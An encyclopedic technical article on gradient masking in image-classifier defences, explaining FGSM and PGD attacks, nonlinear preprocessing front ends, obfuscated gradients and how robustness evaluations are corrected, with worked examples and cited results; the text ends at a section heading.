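# Gradient masking by nonlinear input preprocessing, and how FGSM and PGD attacks get past it

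## Background: adversarial examples, gradient attacks and front ends

Gradient masking is a flaw in some defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give wrong outputs. A defence with this flaw deprives the attacker of useful gradients, which most attacks use to work out what to change, but inputs that fool the model still exist. The flaw often occurs in image-classifier defences that apply a nonlinear processing step to the image before it reaches the neural network.

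### Classifiers, losses and budgets

An image classifier f takes an image, represented as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each class in a fixed set. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, which is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

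Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and needs the gradient with respect to the input image, written ∇ₓL, as Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) explain in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. This gradient has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes every entry in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

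The attacker also needs a limit on how much the image may change, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the picture for another. Most work on front ends uses the L∞ limit, which caps the change to any single value. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) explains that the attacker may then alter every pixel, but none by more than the budget ε. The budget has to be small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image uniform grey. A common setting today, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also adopts, is ε = 8/255, or eight brightness steps of an 8-bit image.

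Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. An attack can fail on an image because no adversarial example lies within the budget or because the attack missed one, and both cases count toward robust accuracy. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

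### FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. A small change δ then raises the loss by about ∇ₓL · δ, a sum with one term per pixel. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when each entry is +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding gradient entry. The perturbation therefore depends only on the signs of the gradient entries. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the worst perturbation within the ε limit. For a neural network it is an approximation, though often a good one. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered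 images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the move in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Here α is the step size, smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which resets any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value and keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within ε of the original image instead of from the image itself. The attacker can also restart several times from different random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

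PGD is normally a stronger attack than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient as it moves. FGSM computes the gradient once, at x, and uses it for the full distance, so if the loss surface bends along the way, some of the signs will be wrong by the end. PGD was stronger even against a network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

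It is harder to say how close PGD comes to the best attack. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five sample images, and for each image the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment supports this for the networks they examined, whose loss climbed steadily and then levelled off during the attack. It doesn't show that PGD is close to the best attack on a system whose gradients point the wrong way, because every restart would follow the same misleading gradients.

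### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of deep networks, whereas earlier accounts had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A single linear unit with weights w outputs the dot product w · x. Adding ε · sign(w) to the input x raises that output by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. For a fixed limit ε on the change to each input, the effect therefore grows in proportion to n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of only 1/255 shifts the output by about 590m. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, and shifts the output by something like 1.5m if the weights are of similar size.

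Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave much like this unit because their designers choose nearly linear components, which are easy to train. They saw a tension between models that are easy to train and models that use nonlinear effects to resist perturbation. If they are right, there is a reason to put a strongly nonlinear preprocessing step between the attacker and the network.

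The hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear" has not held up in its strict form. Many networks are piecewise linear: they divide the space of images into regions and act as a linear function inside each. If the hypothesis were literally right, an image and its FGSM version should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the path towards the FGSM image crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The loss can still keep rising across many small changes of slope, and FGSM does work on ordinary networks, but "too linear" is at best a loose description of why. The hypothesis also does not show that adding a nonlinear stage would make a network robust. Such a stage might remove adversarial examples, or it might only spoil the straight-line estimate that attackers use to find them.

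### Front ends

A front end is a processing step g that runs on the image x before the classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). Most front ends aim to remove the perturbation and return an image close to the original.

JPEG compression is the most familiar front end. It splits the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern, which discards mostly fine detail. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reasoned that an adversarial perturbation probably pushes an image out of the set of JPEG-compressed images, which includes nearly all the photographs classifiers learn from, and that compressing the image again might push it back.

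Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to a small number of levels. With three bits there are eight levels, about 0.143 apart, so a perturbation of 8/255 (about 0.031) usually leaves a pixel rounding to the same level as before. But if pixel values are spread evenly, shifting them all by 8/255 in a given direction carries roughly a fifth of them across a rounding threshold, and each of those then changes by more than four times the original perturbation.

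Denoisers are a broader group. Xu and colleagues smoothed images with a median filter, and Boytsov and colleagues used a denoising neural network. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tried total variation minimisation and image quilting. The first discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image consistent with the rest, while the second reassembles the picture from a library of a million clean patches. Some of these methods are old, but they remain the standard of comparison. For example, *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares a filter modelled on the retina with JPEG at quality 75 and three-bit reduction, the settings Guo and colleagues used.

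Front ends are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Xu and colleagues estimate that training a network to resist attack takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary training. A front end such as rounding or median filtering adds very little computation, leaves the classifier unchanged, and can be combined with other defences. Guo and colleagues add that defences built into a model tend to be designed for a particular kind of attacker, who can then change tactics, whereas image transformations are not.

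Some designers also wanted the front end to be hard to differentiate, as part of the protection. Guo and colleagues wrote that g should ideally be "complex, non-differentiable, and potentially stochastic", so that even an attacker with full knowledge of it would struggle. *Shield* (2018), a defence that compresses each block of the image at a randomly chosen JPEG quality, likewise presents attackers' inability to do more than estimate the transformation as an advantage.

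### What the attacker can use

Whether that obstacle protects the model depends on how much the attacker knows. Three levels of access matter for front ends, though the literature doesn't separate them as clearly as its terms suggest.

An attacker with black-box access can submit images and see the labels or scores the network returns, but not its gradients. The attacker can search at random, estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of nearby images, or build adversarial examples on a different network, since these often transfer to the target.

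The attacker has the weights of the classifier f but no access to the front end g, which Guo and colleagues call the gray-box setting. The attacker can compute the gradient of f exactly and uses it to find a perturbation for f alone. The defender then passes the altered image through g.

A fully white-box attacker knows both g and f and can attack f(g(x)) directly, for instance by backpropagating through both. If the defence is random, the attacker knows how it draws its random numbers but cannot predict the particular draw.

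Many of the disputed results depend on the difference between the last two. Dziugaite and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations without the JPEG front end, on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and compressed the images afterwards. At a budget of 1/255, the attack cut the average probability of the network's original top label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression recovered almost nothing. Guo and colleagues reported better figures from the same kind of test. Against attacks that fooled the undefended network nearly every time, averaging the predictions over thirty random crops gave 40–60% accuracy, and total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30–40%. The undefended network's accuracy on clean images was 76%.

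All of these numbers measure only whether perturbations made for f still fool it after passing through g. They don't measure whether other, equally small perturbations would fool f(g(x)). Rounding and smoothing the input, which Xu and colleagues call squeezing, is an early example of how much the two can differ. It restored the correct label for 84–100% of adversarial examples from an attacker who ignored the defence. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) then describes an attacker who takes the squeezing into account and constructs examples that remain adversarial after it. Xu and colleagues had said that robustness against such an attacker needed more study.

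Papers do not always use these labels in the same way. Boytsov and colleagues also distinguish three levels, but at their middle level the attacker has gradients of the complete model, including the front end, without knowing how it is built. "White-box" can therefore describe a weaker attacker in one paper than in another, so it is safest to check which function the attacker differentiated.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

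The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016), which considers an attacker who sees only the labels that a remote model returns. The attacker queries the model, trains a substitute network to imitate its answers, runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the remote model. The paper uses the term for defences that produce a model without useful gradients, and objects that the attacker can get useful gradients from the substitute instead.

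Their own results include an example of masking. They trained an MNIST network to resist FGSM at a budget of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.4. FGSM succeeded 43.29% of the time using the network's own gradients and 71.25% of the time using the substitute's. The attacker with less information did better, so the network's gradients must have been hiding perturbations that worked. A second network, trained at 0.3 and attacked at 0.4, was not masking. The direct attack on it succeeded 29.56% of the time and the substitute attack 10.30%, as one would ordinarily expect.

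Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how training can hide a network's gradients by accident, as had happened with that network. A network trained against a one-step attack can lower its loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface sharply around each image so that the attack picks poor directions. In their tests, an ImageNet network trained this way had an error rate of 26.6% under a one-step attack using its own gradients and 36.3% under perturbations computed on an undefended network. Its gradients were larger on average than those of the ordinary version (0.17 against 0.10) but much less informative. Taking a small random step before measuring the gradient made the one-step attack considerably stronger.

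*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes gradient masking that a network learns from masking caused by the defence's design. It calls the second kind obfuscated gradients and identifies three types.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains an operation such as rounding that has no useful derivative, or because it is numerically unstable.
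- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices, so that a single measurement misleads.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence loops through many rounds of computation and the derivative shrinks towards zero or blows up along the way.

Each kind of obfuscated gradient has its own countermeasure. Two of these are replacing the step that obstructs the gradient with a differentiable approximation (BPDA) and averaging gradients over many random draws (EOT). Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the defenders had set.

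This kind of obfuscation can be deliberate or accidental, and it can be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it, partly because a defence may come to depend on masking even when its designers try to avoid it.

### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

Two further pieces of equipment recur in the evidence on front ends. One is a defence that does not appear to depend on masking, and so gives a sense of what real robustness costs. In adversarial training the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones, or from a mixture of the two. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

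min over θ of the average of [max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

where θ stands for the weights. The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is the training. Goodfellow and colleagues had used FGSM for the inner step and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but a network trained that way may simply have learned to mislead FGSM. Mądry and colleagues used PGD. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the resulting CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.031 they left it with 47% accuracy, in line with what its makers had claimed, and they judged that it did not obfuscate its gradients.

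Defences have improved slowly since then. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) compares several adversarially trained versions of WRN-28-10, a widely used network, which keep between 55% and 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255. Larger networks can do better. But if a lightweight front end on an ordinary classifier seems to score far above that range, it is worth checking the attack before crediting the defence.

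Those percentages come from AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* so that evaluators would not have to tune anything. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which begins with a large step, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other targets particular wrong classes and uses a loss that depends on ratios of differences between scores. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

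The second loss is included because cross-entropy can mask gradients even without a front end. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes no prediction, but it drives the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with roughly this problem. PGD achieved little against it until they divided the scores by a constant. The second loss is a ratio of score differences, so such rescaling does not affect it.

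Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become a standard benchmark, according to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test, and that caution is warranted for front ends because three of its four attacks depend on gradients and none is designed for a particular g. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) proposes a front end that cleans images with a generative model. It cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of such systems because their gradients were obfuscated, and it uses a 200-step PGD attack with averaged gradients for its main tests.

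## What a nonlinear step does to the gradient: the mathematics

An attacker changes the image x, but the classifier f receives only the preprocessed image g(x). How well a gradient attack works on f(g(x)) depends on how g passes on small changes in x, and on whether the attacker's calculation accounts for this. The numerical examples in this section use invented values unless a source is named.

### The chain rule

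Suppose the attacker adds a small change δ to the image. The Jacobian J of the front end is a table of rates: the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output pixel i changes as input pixel j increases. To first order, the output of the front end changes by Jδ. Write v for the classifier's own gradient, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, taken at g(x). The loss then changes by

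v · (Jδ) = (Jᵀv) · δ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The gradient with respect to the original image is therefore Jᵀv. Each of its entries adds up the effects of one input pixel on all the output pixels, weighted by how strongly the loss depends on each of them. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, start from the same factorisation to design a defence out of several small filters whose gradients disagree.

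The reasoning behind FGSM carries over, with Jᵀv in place of the classifier's gradient. To first order, the best change within the budget is

δ = ε · sign(Jᵀv)

and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of Jᵀv, written ε‖Jᵀv‖₁. An attack that skips the front end uses ε · sign(v) instead. Its first-order gain can never be larger than ε‖Jᵀv‖₁, and it can be negative.

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) point out in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* that this sum of absolute values depends on both the gradient's length and how the gradient is spread across pixel values. For a fixed Euclidean length, the sum is smallest when only one entry of the gradient is nonzero, and √n times larger when all n entries have the same magnitude. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, √n is about 388. A front end can therefore reduce the attacker's gain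 by shrinking the gradient or by concentrating it on a few pixels.

For an image of that size, J has about 22.7 billion entries and would take up roughly 90 gigabytes. The attacker does not need to store it, because backpropagation computes the product Jᵀv without building J, as Guesmi and Shafique explain. The only extra work in a full-gradient attack is the backward pass through g.

### A two-pixel example

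A crude smoothing front end for a two-pixel image might pass the mean of the pixels in full but keep only 5% of the difference between them. Its Jacobian then has 0.525 on the diagonal and 0.475 off it. For simplicity, we assume that the loss is linear and that the classifier's gradient is v = (3, −2) with or without the front end.

Without a front end, FGSM raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε, and the loss rises by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. An attack that ignores the front end when computing the gradient makes the same change. This changes the difference between the pixels but not their mean, so the front end shrinks the change to a twentieth and the loss rises by only 0.25ε. The full gradient is Jᵀv = (0.625, 0.375). Both entries are positive, so the full-gradient attack raises both pixels by ε. The front end does not alter this change, and the loss rises by 3ε − 2ε = ε.

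| Attack | Change to the pixels | Change reaching the classifier | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no front end | (+ε, −ε) | (+ε, −ε) | 5ε |
| Skips the front end | (+ε, −ε) | (+0.05ε, −0.05ε) | 0.25ε |
| Full gradient | (+ε, +ε) | (+ε, +ε) | 1ε |

The fall from 5 to 1 is real protection, because in this linear example no attack within the budget does better than 1ε. The further fall from 1 to 0.25 comes only from the attacker's poor choice of direction. If the prediction flips once the loss has risen by 0.02, the best attack succeeds at ε = 0.004 on the undefended classifier and at 0.02 on the defended one, while the attack that skips the front end needs 0.08. An evaluator who used only that last attack at the common budget of 8/255, about 0.031, would wrongly report that the image was safe.

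How much real protection a filter like this gives depends on how sensitive the classifier is to the patterns the filter removes. With v = (3, 2), for example, the undefended gain is still 5ε, but FGSM already moves both pixels together, so the front end removes nothing and every attack in the table gains 5ε. The filter at least does no harm to first order, because ‖Jᵀv‖₁ cannot exceed ‖v‖₁ when every output pixel is a weighted average of input pixels, with positive weights that add up to 1.

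The apparent part of the protection arises only if g mixes pixels or has a slope that changes sign. If g treats each pixel separately and always increases with it, as a brightness curve does, then J is diagonal with positive diagonal entries. Jᵀv and v then have the same signs, so FGSM gives the same perturbation whether or not it differentiates through g.

Guesmi and Shafique measure how closely two gradients agree by the squared cosine of the angle between them, which they call gradient consensus. It is 1 for parallel gradients, 0 for perpendicular ones, and about 0.18 for v and Jᵀv in the example. They derive a bound under which a perturbation made for one filter rarely works on another when consensus is low. The general idea is sound, but the bound looks too strong because the first-order gain in their proof is proportional to the cosine itself, and a cosine between 0 and 1 is larger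 than its square. Squaring also discards the sign, so gradients pointing in exactly opposite directions score 1, although following one would lower the loss for the other.

In the two-pixel example, the exact gradient was available and gave the best attack. A front end, or the classifier behind it, can spoil that gradient in several ways.

### Rounding

Bit-depth reduction to eight levels rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/7. The output is constant between thresholds, so its derivative is zero there, and the derivative doesn't exist at the thresholds. Software that differentiates through the rounding step returns J = 0, so the gradient with respect to the input, Jᵀv, is also zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the original image. PGD from a random starting point stays where it started, so it only tests robustness to weak random noise.

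Real changes to the input still get through. The seven thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring levels, and a pixel can cross one if it lies within ε of it on either side. At ε = 8/255 the fraction of evenly spread pixel values that can cross is

7 × 2 × 8/255 = 112/255 ≈ 44%

Each crossing moves the output by 1/7, but only half of the crossings go in the direction that raises the loss. If the attacker instead moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of v, about 22% of the pixels cross a threshold and their outputs jump by 1/7, while the other outputs stay the same. The average change in output is 7ε × 1/7 = ε, the same as without rounding. For evenly spread pixels, rounding therefore gives no average protection to first order, even though its computed gradient is zero everywhere.

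Pixel values in photographs are not evenly spread, and the conclusion can change when they are far from the thresholds. If every pixel of a black-and-white drawing lies within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, rounding to two levels removes any perturbation smaller than 0.4. Here the derivative is zero because the output is constant over the whole perturbation budget, so the protection is real. We can't distinguish this drawing from the photograph by the derivative alone; we have to test a change of finite size.

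Rounding has an average slope of 1 over any stretch much longer than the gap between levels, so attackers can use the identity function's derivative in place of rounding's own. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, treat the rounding in JPEG compression the same way. *GateDrain* (2026) tests front ends of this type against an attack that makes a small model on a device so unsure of its answer that the device forwards the image to a larger model in the cloud. The tests ran 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 on 1,000 images, under twelve preprocessing settings that included JPEG, bit-depth reduction and median filtering. When the attack took the preprocessing into account, it caused forwarding at least 99.8% of the time in every setting.

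### Saturation

A sigmoid maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1 by the formula σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 20. The sigmoid is saturated at z = 20, meaning that its curve is nearly flat there.

A program usually computes the slope from σ(z). In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero, even though the format can store the true value of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The same happens for any z above about 17. For negative z, the computed slope becomes zero only when σ(z) underflows, meaning that it falls below the smallest number the format can hold. This takes a z of about −90 or lower. In both cases, a zero slope has no sign for FGSM to use.

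An attacker may still be able to change the output of a saturated unit. For example, a unit might take a weighted sum of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with weights of average magnitude 0.2, and have z = 20. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.25, moving every pixel by that amount against the sign of its weight lowers z by 0.25 × 784 × 0.2, or about 39. The unit goes from fully on to fully off, even though its computed gradient at the starting point was zero.

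Nayebi and Ganguli deliberately built networks that operate in this regime. They took the idea from the branches of biological neurons, which often behave like switches instead of adding up their inputs, and hoped to avoid the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They added a penalty to the training loss that is smallest when every unit is on a flat part of its activation curve, and for a sigmoid unit this penalty is the slope of the curve.

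On MNIST, under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, an ordinary sigmoid network classified 0% of the attacked images correctly, an adversarially trained one 81.71% and the saturated one 94.43%. A saturated convolutional network reached 98.45% and lost almost no clean accuracy. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks, which followed the gradient repeatedly towards a chosen wrong class. In some cases these attacks had still not succeeded against the saturated network after 30 million steps. Nayebi and Ganguli found that the network's response along straight lines between images of different digits had long flat stretches separated by sharp transitions, and suggested that the flatness made the network robust.

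About ten days later, Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained similar networks and looked at the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM did not change the image. FGSM succeeded on 62% of the images it did change.

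To remedy this, they lowered the gain of the sigmoids, the factor that multiplies z, while computing the gradient. A moderate reduction leaves a saturated unit close to 0 or 1 but makes its slope large enough to compute. They then applied the perturbation to the original network, and accuracy fell to 1.7%, compared with 96.6% under plain FGSM. In a version with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, the saturation was in the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Scaling down the scores cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

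This is strong evidence that flatness had hidden the adversarial examples rather than removed them. But Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and said they could not be certain the same attack would work on the original networks. An exactly zero gradient also cannot explain the 30-million-step attack, because it would have left the image unchanged, and Nayebi and Ganguli reported that the image kept changing throughout. Brendel and Bethge suspected that the tiny gradients left in their own saturated network were mostly rounding error, and an attack that followed rounding error for 30 million steps would also keep changing the image.

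An earlier defence relied on saturation in the softmax. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that training a network by distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one dataset and shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to unusually large inputs to the softmax. They scaled those inputs down, made two other small changes to the attack, and got the network to classify 96.4% of MNIST images as a wrong class they had chosen.

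Saturation can also arise without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. One network gave a filled bubble scores of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 1 and about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The second is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to hold at full precision, and the computation returned zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, here (1, 0) − (1, 0), so it was zero, and so were all earlier gradients in the network.

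Mahmood and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two scores, which involves no softmax. At 8/255, this change lowered one network's robust accuracy from 30.4% to zero. Another network, trained only on clearly filled or clearly blank bubbles, had kept 100% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack even at 255/255. That cannot be real robustness, because a budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image. With the new loss, this network's accuracy was still 100% at 8/255, but it fell to 92.1% at 32/255 and to zero at 255/255. A zero gradient therefore shows that the attack has failed to test the network, which may or may not be robust.

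Rescaling works because it changes the size of the gradient far more than its direction. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient for a correctly classified image is the gradient of the difference between the scores, multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. In the ballot example that probability was 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Dividing both scores by 97.8, the gap between them, raises it to 0.27 and leaves the direction unchanged. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generalises this method by dividing the scores by the gap between the top two, then multiplying them by a constant chosen to minimise the error. With more than two classes, the direction can shift somewhat because rescaling changes how much weight each wrong class receives. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*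 (2019) avoids this problem by taking gradients of score differences directly.

### Long computations

Some front ends feed their output back in as input many times. The Jacobian of the whole computation is then the product of the Jacobians of its rounds, so if every round halves the gradient, 100 rounds shrink it to about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of its original size.

A shrinking gradient does not by itself hinder FGSM or PGD. Both use only the sign of each entry, so they take the same step whether the gradient is 1 or 10⁻³⁰. The problem starts when the gradient becomes too small to represent and rounds to zero. A gradient that starts at 1 and halves at each round becomes exactly zero after 150 rounds in 32-bit arithmetic and after 25 in 16-bit.

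Attack code often processes images in batches and averages the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) links this averaging to weaker attacks. It repeats the experiments in 16-bit precision to connect the weakening to vanishing gradients, and corrects the problem by summing the losses instead of averaging them.

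Growing gradients cause a different problem. Suppose each round stretches one pattern of pixels by 10% and shrinks another by 10%. After 50 rounds the first has grown 117-fold and the second has shrunk to 0.005 of its size, so the first pattern determines nearly all the gradient's signs, however sensitive the classifier is to the second. If the front end were linear, those signs would still be right. But pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and an output with a slope of 117 crosses that whole range in a distance of about 0.009, less than a third of the 8/255 budget. The gradient is therefore correct at the starting point but may point in the wrong direction for most of the distance the attacker can travel, which rescaling can't fix.

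Athalye and colleagues encountered exploding gradients in a defence that randomly switches off neurons. The backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero, and they had to fix this before their attack worked. PixelDefend, which proposes a purifier, cites vanishing gradients and computational cost as reasons why an attack through the whole system would be impractical.

### A rippled front end

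A front end can be smooth, leave the image almost unchanged, cause no numerical trouble and still have a useless gradient. Apply this function to each pixel:

g(x) = x + 0.005 · sin(400x)

The output never differs from the input by more than 0.005, or little more than one brightness step of an 8-bit image. The slope is 1 + 2cos(400x), which ranges from −1 to 3. It is negative for a third of all pixel values, and an attacker who follows the exact gradient there moves the pixel in the wrong direction.

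The slope is misleading because it is accurate only over a much shorter distance than the attacker intends to move the pixel. One full ripple spans 0.0157 on the pixel scale, so a move of 8/255 covers almost exactly two. The ripples nearly cancel over that distance, and the front end behaves almost like the identity function, changing the output by 8/255 to within 0.0001 wherever the pixel started. The first-order formula therefore predicts about three times the actual change at a pixel where the slope is 3, and a change in the wrong direction where the slope is −1.

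This front end gives essentially no protection. The attack that skips it now has the better gradient, although it was the weaker attack in the two-pixel example. Taking smaller steps doesn't help the attack that uses the exact gradient, because the function has a local peak in every ripple and an attack taking small steps gets stuck there.

### When exact backpropagation is enough

The gradient through the front end is a good guide when it isn't lost to numerical error and when the slope at the starting point predicts how the output changes over the rest of the move. The second condition depends on curvature. For a front end that acts on each pixel separately, the first-order formula has an error of at most ½Cε², where C is the largest second derivative. If C is 1, the error at ε = 8/255 is at most 0.0005, which is under 2% of the move. For the ripple, C is 800 and the possible error is 0.39,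 over twelve times the move.

Many front ends meet both conditions. Blurring is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere. Cropping only selects pixels and rescaling is linear, as Mucsányi and colleagues note, so the attacker can treat front end and classifier as one network and attack it in the usual way. Athalye and colleagues observe that when g is smooth and differentiable, computing gradients through the combined system is "often sufficient to circumvent the defense". It is not always sufficient, because a mathematically smooth function can still bend sharply within the budget, as the ripple does. Athalye and colleagues add in a footnote that an attacker can use a stand-in even on a differentiable network, to get a more useful gradient. Boytsov and colleagues later trained a differentiable front end, close to the identity, for which a stand-in was necessary.

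Some designers have also tried to make the stand-in fail. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) noted that the usual stand-in replaces the derivative of g with 1, which makes sense only if g(x) is close to x. So they proposed front ends that include a step with no derivative and randomly move the image far from the original while preserving the classifier's predictions. They reported that attacks combining BPDA and EOT succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds.

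These properties make particular gradients hard to compute, but none of them limits how far the loss can rise within the budget. Moving the image far from the original does not by itself give strong protection either. Shifting a picture sideways by three pixels can change almost every value in it, but the Jacobian of the shift only rearranges the entries of the gradient. An attacker who knows the shift can undo this, and one who knows only how the defence draws its shifts can average the gradient over many sampled shifts.

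## Front ends with a theoretical case for removing perturbations

To protect a classifier against every attack within the budget, a front end has to limit how far any permitted perturbation can move the classifier's output. Upamanyu Madhow, Ramtin Pedarsani and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the strongest attempt to prove that a nonlinear front end can do this. Their first design discards most of the image's components, and a later one rounds off the remaining components.

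### The sparsifying front end

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that a few well-chosen patterns can describe most natural images. It uses a basis of N patterns, ψ₁ to ψ_N, for an image of N pixels. Each pattern has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The coefficient ψₖ · x measures how much of pattern k the image x contains. The front end computes all N coefficients, keeps the K largest in magnitude, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the image. In the experiments, the patterns are wavelets, most of which cover only a small patch of the image.

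The analysis makes two assumptions about the image. The first is that it has at most K nonzero coefficients, so the front end leaves a clean image unchanged. The second is that the perturbation does not alter which coefficients the front end keeps. An attacker with budget ε can change coefficient k by at most ε‖ψₖ‖₁, where ‖ψₖ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the pattern. The second assumption therefore holds whenever

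smallest kept coefficient > 2ε · (largest ‖ψₖ‖₁)

because even if a kept coefficient shrinks and a discarded one grows, they cannot change places. The front end then acts on the perturbation as a fixed linear projection P, which removes everything except the part that lies along the K kept patterns.

### Where K/N comes from

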